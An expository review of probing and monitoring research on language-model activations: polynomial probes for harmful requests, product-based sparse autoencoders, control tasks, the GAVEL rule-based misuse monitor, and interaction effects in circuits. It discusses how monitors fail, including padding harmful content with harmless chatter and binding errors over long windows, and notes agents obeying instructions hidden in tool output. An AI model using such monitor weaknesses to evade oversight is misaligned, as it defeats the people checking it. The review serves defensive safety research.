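where each **u**ᵣ is a learned direction, each λᵣ is a learned number, and *r* runs from 1 to 64. This is a symmetric low-rank factorisation. It is low-rank because it uses only 64 directions, and symmetric because *z*₁*z*₂ and *z*₂*z*₁ always get the same weight. In Gemma, the quadratic part then has about 344,000 adjustable numbers instead of 14.4 million.

It may not be obvious that powers of single directions can stand in for products of different ones. For two directions **a** and **b**,

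(**z** · **a**)(**z** · **b**) = ¼(**z** · (**a** + **b**))² − ¼(**z** · (**a** − **b**))².

Two squared terms therefore give one product, so 64 squared terms can represent at least 32 products, each of which may depend on every unit in the layer.

The researchers trained the classifier one degree at a time. They fitted a linear probe by logistic regression and froze it, trained the quadratic terms to improve its predictions, froze those too, and continued up to the fifth degree. The polynomial can therefore be cut off at any degree and still work as a classifier. With early exit, the classifier converts its score so far into a probability and computes the next degree only if that probability is not close enough to 0 or 1. This often matched the full polynomial's performance with only slightly more compute than the linear probe.

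Early exit could fail badly on an XOR whose parts are rare. Suppose, as before, that each part is true of 10 percent of the data. The best-fitting logistic regression then gives a probability of about 1 percent when neither part is true, 89 percent when one is, and 99.98 percent when both are. Only the last prediction is wrong, and it is the most confident. If the classifier stops below 5 percent and above 95 percent, it will use extra computation when one part is true, which the linear probe already gets right, and stop with the wrong answer when both are.

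### Results on harmful requests

Oldfield and colleagues tested the classifier on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training examples and 1,700 test examples, many of them disguised attempts to get past a model's safeguards. They averaged the residual stream over all tokens in each prompt. They also trained a linear probe, a bilinear probe (which uses products of pairs of activations), and an MLP probe (a small neural network with one hidden layer and about as many weights as the polynomial). The table gives F1 scores in percent on the test set, averaged over five training runs.

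| Model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Polynomial of degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points, about 0.9 on average. It also scored slightly higher than the MLP on every model, though the bilinear probe did better on Llama. These differences are small. A score on 1,700 examples has a sampling error of nearly a point, although some of that error cancels when the probes share a test set.

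The gains were sometimes larger on the held-out examples from the training set that the researchers used to tune the probes. On Qwen, the polynomial was ahead by 1.85 points on those examples but by only 0.04 on the test set. Most of what the products captured in that model was apparently specific to how the training set was made.

The largest gains were much bigger. On Gemma, accuracy rose by almost 10 points for requests about private information and for requests about social stereotypes. When the researchers tested the Gemma probes on another dataset, ToxicChat, F1 rose from 46.3 with the linear probe to 57.7 with the polynomial probe, and both precision and recall improved. An MLP that could also exit early reached 53.0, so a different kind of flexible probe achieved more than half of that gain.

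The average and best gains did not come from a few recognisable combinations. For the request "Provide me instructions for making a nuclear bomb", the constant, linear and quadratic terms together gave a score of 18.11, of which the two most important pairs of neurons (here, coordinates of the residual stream) contributed about 0.005 each. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations are dense and hard for people to interpret. They also found that polynomials with only one direction per degree did not reliably beat the linear probe. If harmfulness were an XOR of two clean attributes, one squared term would have been enough, because (*x*₁ + *x*₂)² equals 2 + 2*x*₁*x*₂ when both parts are −1 or +1.

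### Products inside an autoencoder

Products might be easier to read if they combined latents. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, trained sparse autoencoders with products in the decoder. They kept the usual encoder. An ordinary decoder adds one fixed direction for each active latent, scaled by the latent's activation. PolySAE's decoder adds further vectors for pairs and triples:

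**x̂** = **b** + Σ *zᵢ***a**ᵢ + λ₂ Σ *zᵢzⱼ***b**ᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ *zᵢzⱼzₖ***c**ᵢⱼₖ.

A low-rank factorisation limits the extra weights to about 3 percent for GPT-2. The formula resembles the earlier account of interference, in which two attributes together add a vector **d** that neither adds alone. The decoder can use the vector **b**ᵢⱼ to reproduce such a **d**.

The main example is "Starbucks". Suppose one latent is active on "star" and another on "coffee". An ordinary decoder can only add their two directions, and the sum need not point towards a coffee chain, so the autoencoder has to give the company its own latent. PolySAE can keep the two general latents and represent the company with a vector that it adds when both are active. But it adds the same vector on any other token where both are active, so the product of their activations at a single token does not distinguish a meaningful compound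 from a coincidence.

The researchers compared autoencoders with and without products on four language models of up to two billion parameters, using three methods of enforcing sparsity. They probed for occupations, languages, review sentiment and other labels. PolySAE raised the average F1 score in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 12.3 points, with an average gain of about 8. The gains were smallest in the largest model, Gemma-2-2B, where they averaged about 3 points and scores fell on some tasks.

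However, the probe behind these scores used only the latent with the largest mean difference, so the detector included no products. The experiment shows that training with a polynomial decoder can yield latents that are better for screening, which supports the case for screening at least as much as the case for products. The advantage also shrinks when the probe can use five latents. Adding the reported improvements to the single-latent scores gives an average advantage of about 5.5 points, and one Gemma comparison changes from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 7.

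Reconstruction is a more direct test of whether the activations contain these interaction vectors, and the products did not help there. The error was slightly higher with the products in seven of the 12 comparisons and lower in three.

Koromilas and colleagues also tested whether the decoder had merely learned which latents occur together. Across pairs of latents in GPT-2, the strength of the interaction had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often both were active. They report a correlation of 0.82 between co-occurrence and the covariance of an ordinary autoencoder's latents. The low correlation shows that the interaction weights don't simply track co-occurrence. But random weights would also have a correlation near zero, and covariance is itself largely a measure of co-occurrence, so the contrast between the two figures is weak evidence that the interactions are meaningful.

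For better evidence, the researchers asked a language model to judge whether 70,000 of the interactions matched the compound that their two latents suggested. About 12 percent scored above 0.9. The strength of this evidence depends on how often randomly paired latents would score that high. The researchers also steered GPT-2 by adding pairs of decoder directions to its activations. With the latents for "Canada" and "oil", the model continued a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". For 21 of 27 concepts, PolySAE's directions moved the model closer to the intended compound than an ordinary autoencoder's did. But the steering used the sum of the two single-latent directions and left out the product vector, so it tested the latents rather than their interactions.

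### Can a linear encoder expose a parity?

A latent in PolySAE is a weighted sum of activations with negative values cut to zero. If a layer contains only directions for *a* and *b*, no single latent of this type can detect their XOR. Two latents can do it together:

*z*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*) and *z*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*).

One encoder unit is active on "*a* but not *b*" and another on "*b* but not *a*", so a linear probe that adds them detects XOR. If the data are balanced, each unit is active on half the positives and none of the negatives. This gives each a mean difference of 0.5, so screening would find both. The encoder's cut at zero is nonlinear, and the encoder has in effect computed the XOR even though the model had not.

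Training may or may not produce these two latents, though sparsity favors them somewhat. An autoencoder with separate latents for "only *a*", "only *b*" and "both" needs just one active latent where an autoencoder with latents for *a* and *b* may need two. PolySAE reduces this advantage because it can represent "both" through the vector for the pair. It would then be more likely to keep general latents for *a* and *b*, and a detector for their XOR would have to multiply them. With 64 latents active on a token, only 2,016 pairwise products are nonzero.

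Such a product depends on both latents staying active when the attributes occur together. Bolik and colleagues' experiment with nouns and adjectives suggests that they may not. If each latent stays active on 80 percent of the joint cases, independently of the other, their product is active on only 64 percent.

### Features that need two coordinates

So far, every part has had its own direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need at least two dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two pieces that are either statistically independent or never active together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two were independent. A feature that cannot be split either way is irreducible.

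To find candidates, the researchers grouped latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations using one group at a time, and scored each result by how far it was from being reducible. In three of the GPT-2 groups, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century formed circles. Most high-scoring groups had no clear interpretation, and the researchers were unsure whether interpretable cases are rare or their method missed them.

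On an ideal circle, each day has two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle.

| Day | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

A probe given only the cosine can't tell Tuesday from Sunday, Wednesday from Saturday, or Thursday from Friday. A linear probe with both coordinates can detect any single day, because a straight line can cut off one corner of the heptagon. It can also detect the weekend, whose days are neighbours. But it can't detect "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" if the layer represents weekdays only by their position on the circle. That takes a polynomial of degree three, because a polynomial of degree *k* can change sign at most 2*k* times around a circle, so it can pick out up to *k* separate groups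 of neighbouring days.

Weekday arithmetic makes a stronger case for products. XOR is addition with a remainder after division by 2, and "two days from Monday" is addition with a remainder after division by 7. If all 49 pairs of a starting day and a number of days from one to seven are equally common, neither part alone carries any information about the answer. Suppose both parts lie on circles, at angles α and β. The answer's cosine is

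cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

and its sine is also built from products of the four coordinates. A detector for "the answer is Wednesday" would need these products at any layer where the model has not yet worked out the answer.

Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. To test whether these models use the circle, the researchers replaced the starting day's position on it with that of another day and set the rest of the activation at that token to its average. In early layers, this moved the models towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 has the circles too but correctly answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions, about as many as it would get by guessing. So researchers can decode a circle from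 a model that doesn't use it for a given task.

### Control tasks and selectivity

The main objection to adding products is that the detector may then compute the combination that the researcher wants to attribute to the model. A flexible probe given clean directions for "living" and "female" will find their XOR, whether or not the model ever combined them. An MLP probe can do the same without explicit products, because its hidden layer can learn them.

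*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task that Durrani and colleagues used. In this task, a second copy of the probe learns a fixed random label for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus the copy's accuracy on the control task.

Suppose two probes are trained to distinguish past-tense verbs from present-tense ones. "Walked" and "jumped" both count as past in the real task, but in the control task "walked" might be in class A and "jumped" in class B. If a linear probe gets 92 percent on the real task and 55 percent on the control, its selectivity is 37 points. An MLP that gets 95 and 75 percent is more accurate on both tasks, but its selectivity is only 20 points, and its extra accuracy on the real task may come from memorising verbs.

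Low selectivity can be a sign of a good representation as well as of an overly powerful probe, because a representation that identifies words clearly makes random labels easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the probes ran on a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one.

For combinations, high selectivity can mislead too. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But a probe that uses only two clean units and their product can detect the XOR of the two units perfectly. With four adjustable numbers, including the constant, it is far too simple to memorise random labels for a thousand words, so its control accuracy stays near 50 percent. Its selectivity is then about 50 points, the highest possible for a balanced label, even though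 the probe itself does the multiplication.

A more relevant control would be to train the same probe on the XORs of many arbitrary pairs of attributes that the model has little reason to combine, such as the speaker's name and the word "not" in Marks's experiments. If the probe does equally well on those pairs, its success on the interesting pair is no evidence that the model treats that pair specially.

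### Linear and nonlinear probes compared

Hewitt and Liang found that linear and bilinear probes were the most selective in their tests on ELMo, an early language model. MLPs were the most accurate at predicting which words in a sentence depend on one another grammatically, even with settings chosen for selectivity. Bilinear probes, which use products of pairs of activations, therefore could not capture some information about sentence structure.

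Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, repeated the comparison in six languages and on 25 models, from BERT to models with eight billion parameters. They trained linear and MLP probes to identify a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its grammatical features, such as tense. For dictionary forms, the MLPs were slightly more accurate at most depths but less selective. For grammatical features, both probes were accurate, and the linear ones were again more selective on average, though this varied between models. They conclude that the MLPs' extra capacity mostly captured spurious patterns. The result for dictionary forms warrants some caution, because a layer that encodes the word "walked" helps a probe learn both its dictionary form and its random label. Both tasks also concern properties of single words, so the results provide little evidence about combinations.

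*Refit the Probe* (2026) studied networks trained on parity and other formal tasks. Linear probes decoded parity with at least 99.97 percent accuracy, while control probes with shuffled labels stayed at about 50 percent. So when training requires a network to keep track of parity, the network may well represent it along a direction, in which case a detector needs no products. In another test on these networks, the accuracy of a probe with one hidden layer ranged from about five points below that of a linear probe to about five points above it.

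Flexible probes have also had mixed results in large models. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared four probe designs for detecting statements that a model believes to be false. In all but one of the larger models, the four designs had AUCs within 0.05 of one another. In the remaining model, the linear probe scored 0.89, the MLP scored 0.94, and the other two designs, which also read across layers or tokens, scored 0.98.

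These comparisons suggest that product terms rarely help much on the concepts researchers usually test. They are weaker evidence about XORs of balanced attributes, because few of the tasks resembled such XORs.

### What a gain from products means

If a polynomial probe reliably beats a well-trained linear one on fresh data, the layer contains information about the label that the linear probe did not capture. That information can come from a single unit rather than a combination of attributes. For example, the earlier unit equals 1 on every negative example and either 0 or 2 on the positives, so (*z* − 1)² separates the classes perfectly. Polynomial and MLP probes can both fit such curves, so a higher F1 alone does not show that a probe is using interactions.

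A researcher can check this by letting the probe use squares of single units but no products of different units. The check depends on the choice of coordinates, since the square of a direction spread over two units contains their product. The check works best when the researcher already knows the attributes' directions and can add their product to the linear probe as an extra input.

If the gain survives and does come from a product, it is evidence that both parts are present in the layer, but not that the model has combined them. In Oldfield and colleagues' experiment, the activations were averaged over a whole prompt, so a product could combine an attribute at the first token with one at the last even if the model never did. And if the model had already represented the XOR strongly along its own direction, the linear probe would have done well and the product would have added little. A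 large gain on an XOR therefore suggests, if anything, that the model has not yet made the combination linearly readable at that layer.

Comparing layers gives better evidence. If a product probe beats a linear probe in an early layer but the linear probe matches it in a later one, the model probably combined the parts in between. The counting statements that Poulis and colleagues tested would suit this experiment, because linear probes needed later layers to detect whether "exactly two" of five cities were in a given country. A product probe on the separate facts might succeed in earlier layers. To find out whether the model relies on the combination, a researcher would still have to change the combination inside the model while keeping both parts fixed, and see whether the output changes.

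## The case for detecting the parts and combining them by a rule

A probe with product terms still has to learn the combination from labelled examples of it. A researcher who already knows the rule for combining the parts can instead train one detector for each part, on data about that part alone, and apply the rule to the detectors' outputs.

For out-of-date biographies, one detector would learn to identify the present tense, and another to identify living people. The rule flags an entry when exactly one of them is positive. Balancing the four combinations of tense and living status does not hurt these detectors, because neither is trained on labels for the mismatch. If each detector is correct 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the rule is correct 90.5 percent of the time (when both detectors are right or both are wrong), well above the 75 percent ceiling for a linear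 probe on the two parts.

The same approach helps with a part that is nearly always true, such as "English" in the earlier example, because a researcher can train an English detector separately on equal numbers of English and non-English texts. Data collection also gets easier, since a rule over ten parts needs ten datasets, while covering every combination of the parts would take 1,024 kinds of example.

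However, this approach requires someone to name every part, collect data for it and write the correct rule. The layer must also represent each part in a form that a detector can read, including when the other parts are present.

### How GAVEL works

In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor of this kind for misuse of language models. In conference slides on the system, Pankajakshan, Zloczower and colleagues (2026) argue that harmful behaviour emerges from combinations of smaller patterns that are too subtle for a broad label such as "harmful" to capture.

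The parts are "cognitive elements", things a model may be doing or discussing as it writes a token. The researchers defined 23 of them, including telling the user to click something, making a threat, pretending to be human and discussing taxes. For each element, they had GPT-4.1 write about 300 short texts, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" for threats. They told the monitored model to think about the element while revising each text, and recorded its activations on the tokens it generated. This gave more accurate detectors than simply feeding the texts to the model.

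The recorded activations are the outputs of the attention heads from consecutive middle and late layers, joined into one vector per token. On Mistral-7B, detectors flagged 20 percent of harmless conversations when they used MLP activations and 1 percent when they used attention outputs.

A small recurrent network reads these vectors five tokens at a time and gives a separate probability for each element. The probabilities need not add up to one, so several elements can be present at once. GAVEL then builds a presence vector with a 1 for every element whose probability has passed its threshold anywhere in a window of recent tokens. In the experiments, the window usually covered the whole conversation.

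The last step applies rules written with AND, OR and NOT to the presence vector. The phishing rule is

create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information).

The first element is a task the model carries out, the next two are instructions to a person, and the last is a topic. Three invented conversations illustrate the rule.

| Conversation | Create content | Click or enter | Provide or give | Personal information | Flagged? |
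|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a fake bank email with a login link | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Writing a product description | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Explaining how to reset a password | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

An operator can change the rule without retraining the detectors, and can see which elements triggered an alarm and at which tokens.

### Detection and false alarms

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse, from phishing to romance scams. For each kind, they used GPT-4.1 to generate 150 misuse conversations and 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. They set aside 50 of the 150 misuse conversations for choosing thresholds. The table shows results for Mistral-7B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse conversations that a detector flags and the share of harmless conversations that it does not flag.

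| Detector | AUC, average | Balanced accuracy, average | False-positive rate, average | False-positive rate, phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Classifier trained on whole misuse categories | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 (reads the text) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| RepBending (fine-tunes the model to refuse) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| CAST (projects activations on one direction) | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

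The classifier in the second row is the most relevant comparison, because it also reads attention outputs but learns each misuse category as a whole. Its false alarms on phishing are weaker evidence for splitting concepts into parts than they appear, because it was trained on 9,000 misuse conversations and no harmless ones. It learned to tell phishing from racism, but had no examples of innocent conversations about phishing. A classifier trained on the whole combination, with near misses among its negative examples, would have been a harder test.

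On ordinary conversations, the ranking reverses, and GAVEL has more false positives than the category classifier. GAVEL flagged 8.8 percent of a sample from UltraChat and 0.8 percent of one from DialogueSum, two public collections of dialogue. The category classifier flagged 3 percent of the UltraChat sample and none of the DialogueSum sample. The low false-positive rates in the table therefore don't carry over to all harmless text.

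GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, which may have made the elements easier to recognise. On samples from three outside benchmarks, GAVEL caught 76 percent of phishing cases and 91 to 98 percent of cases in three other categories, using elements and rules drafted by an automated tool. Rozenfeld and colleagues report no false-positive rates for those samples.

When told what to look for, GPT-4 did about as well as GAVEL on plain misuse. When attackers padded the harmful content with harmless chatter, GPT-4 caught at most 55 percent of cases in any category, while GAVEL caught at least 86 percent in every category. The presence vector helps here because later chatter cannot remove an element from it when the window covers the whole conversation. However, the comparison reports only recall, and extra text creates more chances for false alarms.

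### Do the detectors work when parts overlap?

Each training example in GAVEL is labeled for only one element and counts as a negative for the other 22. The network could therefore learn to treat signs of taxation as evidence against a threat, and then miss a threat about taxes. The rule for tax scams requires these two elements. An XOR direction of the kind that Marks found could cause the same failure, since no training example was designed to contain two elements.

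Rozenfeld and colleagues report that the detectors nevertheless generalise to overlapping elements. Their evidence is that 54 percent of dialogues had tokens where several elements passed their thresholds, and they plot three of these dialogues. The network can therefore give two positive outputs at once, but some of those outputs may be wrong. The good results on whole conversations are only indirect evidence that the detectors handle overlap, because a rule can succeed by finding the threat at one token and the taxes at another.

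A direct test would have people label tokens where two elements overlap, then compare a detector's recall on those tokens with its recall on tokens where its element appears alone. The result would matter beyond GAVEL because many sparse autoencoder latents for a noun don't activate when adjectives come before it.

The thresholds also weaken the claim that the parts need only their own data. The researchers set them using both 20 checked dialogues per element and the held-out misuse conversations, so examples of the combinations influenced the detectors.

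### How errors pass through a rule

Suppose a conjunction has three parts, and each part's detector is positive in 95 percent of cases where the part is present and 5 percent of cases where it is absent. If the detectors' errors are independent, the chance that all three are positive is the product of their individual chances.

| Parts actually present | Calculation | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
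| All three | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 | 85.7% |
| Exactly two | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 | 4.5% |
| Exactly one | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.24% |
| None | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.01% |

The conjunction loses recall with every added part, but it gives very few false alarms on text that contains none of the parts or only one. If each part is present in 10 percent of the data, independently, the full combination occurs in one input in 1,000, and 31 percent of the flagged inputs contain it. A single detector for the combination, with the same 95 percent detection rate and 5 percent false-alarm rate, would be right in about 2 percent of its alarms.

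An OR has the opposite effect. With the same error rates, at least one of the three alternatives in the phishing rule would be falsely positive 14 percent of the time, so the rule would flag nearly 14 percent of requests for harmless content that involve none of them. When a rule contains a NOT, failing to detect the negated part can cause a false alarm.

Independence is doubtful when one network produces all the outputs, because an unusual writing style may cause errors in several of them at once. Without assuming independence, the recall of the three-part conjunction can be anywhere from 85 to 95 percent, and the false-positive rate with only two parts present can be anywhere from 0 to 5 percent. Correlated errors therefore can't hurt this rule much as long as the individual rates hold.

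Those rates are much harder to maintain over a long window. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent per check becomes 40.1 percent over ten independent checks, as Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. If the checks depend on one another in an unknown way, the combined rate can be anywhere between 5 and 50 percent.

If two parts of the conjunction each appear once in a window of ten checks and the third never appears, the chance of a false alarm rises from 4.5 percent for a single check to about 38 percent, because the third detector has ten opportunities to make a mistake. A conversation of 1,000 tokens contains 200 of GAVEL's five-token segments. To keep an element's false-positive rate at 5 percent over the whole conversation, its detector could wrongly fire on only about one segment in 3,900, if errors were independent.

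A detector with a high AUC can still fail to meet such a demand. Gao tested a monitor that predicted whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUC was 0.92, but at the threshold chosen to limit false alarms to 5 percent, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

### Parts that belong to different things

Even if detectors find every part perfectly, combining the parts can give a false alarm when they belong to different people or acts. For example, a passage might mention a living male soccer player and a dead female singer. "Living", "female" and "soccer player" are all present, but the passage mentions no living female soccer player. Matching each attribute to the right person or act is called binding.

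In logical notation, the presence vector for two parts *A* and *B* tests

∃*x* *A*(*x*) ∧ ∃*y* *B*(*y*),

which means that something has *A* and something has *B*. The concept usually requires one thing with both:

∃*x* (*A*(*x*) ∧ *B*(*x*)).

The phishing rule has this weakness too. If a user asks for a bakery newsletter and later asks how to save the file, the model creates content and then tells the user to click a button. The whole-conversation window would contain both elements, so the rule would flag the conversation even though the newsletter contains no request to click anything.

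The problem grows with the length of the window. Suppose a conversation contains ten acts, and each has a 10 percent chance of containing *A* and an independent 10 percent chance of containing *B*. Both parts would appear somewhere in 42 percent of such conversations, but fewer than 10 percent of conversations would have both in the same act. More than three quarters of the alarms from a rule over the presence vector would be false, even if its detectors never made a mistake.

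Shorter windows reduce this error, but they miss combinations whose parts are far apart. Requiring all the parts at the same token may be too strict, since a model can represent a person's occupation at one token and their sex at another. The detector needs some information about which attribute belongs to which person.

Language models seem to carry information about which attribute belongs to which entity. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposes that a model adds a shared tag, or binding ID, to the activations of an entity and its attribute. When the researchers swapped the positions of two attributes' activations, the model still paired each attribute with its original entity, which suggests it was matching tags. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a subspace that mainly encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear,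 and changing activations within it affected which attribute the model paired with which entity.

A detector could in principle read these tags and count two parts as a match only if their tags agree, but this may not be reliable in long texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten binding tasks, reports that positional information works well for entities near the beginning or end of a text but becomes diffuse in the middle. The models also relied on two other mechanisms, which the paper calls lexical and reflexive. A detector that read only the positional signal would probably make most of its binding errors in the middle of a conversation.

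### Do models have separate parts for logical rules?

GAVEL applies AND and OR outside the model, so an alarm doesn't show whether the model itself had combined the parts. Checking this would be easier if models represented logical operators separately from attributes. Changing a representation of "or" to one of "and" should then turn "blue or a circle" into "blue and a circle" without changing the two attributes.

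There is behavioural evidence that language models can learn such rules from examples. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models lists of objects described by size, colour and shape, with labels showing which ones a made-up adjective applied to. The models then had to label new objects. The language models fitted people's answers at least as well as Bayesian models with built-in logical operators. The two kinds of model made different predictions about which rules learners would infer, so Loo and colleagues think it unlikely that the language models merely implement the Bayesian solution.

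A Brown University thesis, *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), aimed to find the operators inside the model, using rules such as "blue or green triangle". Its main experiment would test whether a model handles "yellow XOR circle" by treating XOR as a single operation or by building it from AND, OR and NOT. The planned method, Boundless Distributed Alignment Search, learns a rotation of the activations that best matches each variable in a proposed account of the model's computation, then checks whether changing that part of the activations changes the output as the account predicts. The thesis gives no results for this experiment, so it provides no evidence on whether attributes and operators are separable.

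It does give preliminary results on the related question of whether a model labels objects using the same rule that it states in words. The experiment used activation patching on a small Llama 3.1 model, copying activations between a normal run and one with disturbed example labels. It tested the rules "not a circle" and "blue or a circle". Some patches changed how the model labelled the new object, but none of those also changed the rule it stated.

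Two further tests suggest that the model's stated rule was partly an after-the-fact justification. The rule changed about 80 percent of the time when the model had to label a different object from the same examples, and about 90 percent of the time when the author swapped the model's label before asking for the rule.

This is weak evidence against a single stored rule. The author ran the patching only once per rule. Small models had also done poorly when asked to label objects and explain their labels together, while Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B had done much better, so the result may not apply to those larger models. A model could also use separate operators for labelling without being able to report them.

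### Where the rule comes from

A system that combines separate detectors by a rule can apply only the rules people have written, and it misses any case those rules leave out. GAVEL's phishing rule omits instructions to download a file, although the system has an element for them, so a message that asked only for a download would satisfy none of the rule's three alternatives. The rule for election propaganda is too broad, because it requires only "create content" and "electoral politics", which a neutral article on how to vote would also satisfy.

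Rozenfeld and colleagues partly automate the writing with a tool that uses language models to draft elements, example texts and rules from a person's description of the misuse. Because the tool starts from that description, it cannot solve the harder problem of discovering that two harmless-looking attributes together mark a concept nobody has described.

*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) learns the combining rule from labelled examples of the concept. It converts sparse autoencoder latents into yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a latent was active anywhere in the text, and searches for a small circuit of AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates. Across 24 tasks on Gemma-2-9B, the circuits used fewer than four latents on average and reached 80.5 percent accuracy, compared with 81.7 percent for a probe on about 16,000 latents. However, the circuits could use every layer and token, while the probe used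 only one layer at the last token. When both had the same access, circuits of up to five gates scored 7.6 points lower than the probe.

Before building a circuit, though, GateWatch ranks each input separately by the size of the difference between how often it is active on positive examples and on negative ones. For yes-or-no inputs, this is the absolute mean difference, which is zero for both parts of a balanced XOR. The ranking would therefore discard both parts before the search for a circuit began, even though a single XOR gate could detect the concept.

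## How much combinations of features matter to what the model does

The importance of detecting the parts of a combination depends partly on how much combinations affect the model's behaviour. Probes can't measure this, so researchers remove a model's components one at a time, then together, and check whether the joint effect on the output equals the sum of the separate effects. If it usually does, studying components one at a time explains the model's behaviour fairly well.

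### Removing inputs singly and together

Suppose two inputs, A and B, feed the same component, and both have a value of 1. Removing an input means setting it to 0.

| How A and B combine | Output with both | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Drop from A alone plus drop from B alone | Drop from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
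| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Removing either input to the AND breaks it, so removing them one at a time shows that both matter, but adding up the two drops counts the same damage twice. Removing one input to the OR changes nothing because the other is enough, so someone who only removes one component at a time would wrongly conclude that neither input matters.

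Single removals and screening therefore miss different parts. On balanced data, screening finds the parts of an OR, which have a mean difference of 0.67. It misses the parts of an XOR, even though removing one flips the output. These flips can cancel when averaged, because removing A raises the output when B is present and lowers it when B is absent, so researchers should average the absolute change.

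A common interaction score is the joint drop minus the sum of the separate drops, which is −1 for the AND, 1 for the OR and 2 for the XOR. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that a single signed score per pair mixes up redundancy and synergy. In the table, for example, the score is positive both for the OR, where either input can replace the other, and for the XOR, where neither input is useful alone.

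Setting a component to zero is a crude way of removing it. Many researchers instead use activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with the one it has on an altered prompt. In noising, they run the model on the original prompt and insert one activation from the altered prompt. In denoising, they run it on the altered prompt and restore one original activation. Denoising is like removing both inputs and then putting one back, which is enough to switch on the OR but not the AND. It therefore detects the inputs to the OR but not those to the AND, while noising does the reverse.

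In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this difference to sort the connections between components in GPT-2 small. The model's main task was to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They classed a connection as AND if it mattered only under noising, as OR if it mattered only under denoising, and as additive if it mattered under both. As a check, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, and removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one.

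The AND connections usually came from components with different jobs, and the OR connections from components with the same job. Additive connections contributed the most to the output, which favours one-at-a-time methods. But a connection counted as additive if it mattered in both tests, so this group would also include connections with a moderate interaction. One search method found nearly equal numbers of all three types, while another found many more additive connections.

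With two of the three search methods the researchers tried, adding the missing OR connections hardly changed how well the selected connections reproduced the model's normal output. The exception was a gradient-based method that cannot detect either input of an OR under noising. But when the researchers removed the selected connections from the model, performance fell further if the selection included the OR connections. Missing an OR input may therefore have little effect on how well we can describe the model's normal behaviour, but make predictions about the effects of an edit much less accurate.

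### Backups in a known circuit

GPT-2 small has a well-documented mechanism that behaves much like an OR. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, three attention heads known as name movers copy the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin by which the model scored the right name above the wrong one. It was 2.57 in the intact model and still 2.29 after they removed all three name movers. Eight backup heads compensated for most of the loss, raising their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

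Ranking heads by how much damage removing each one alone causes barely identified the backups, with an AUC of 0.60. Gong and colleagues also prove that a better score for single components would not always help, because a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect in the intact model as an irrelevant component. No score based on these measurements can then tell the two apart.

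Their own method measures the effect of removing each head from the intact model, and again after the name movers have been removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. This had an AUC of 0.94 without testing every pair of heads, but someone has to know which heads to remove first. When the researchers started by removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40.

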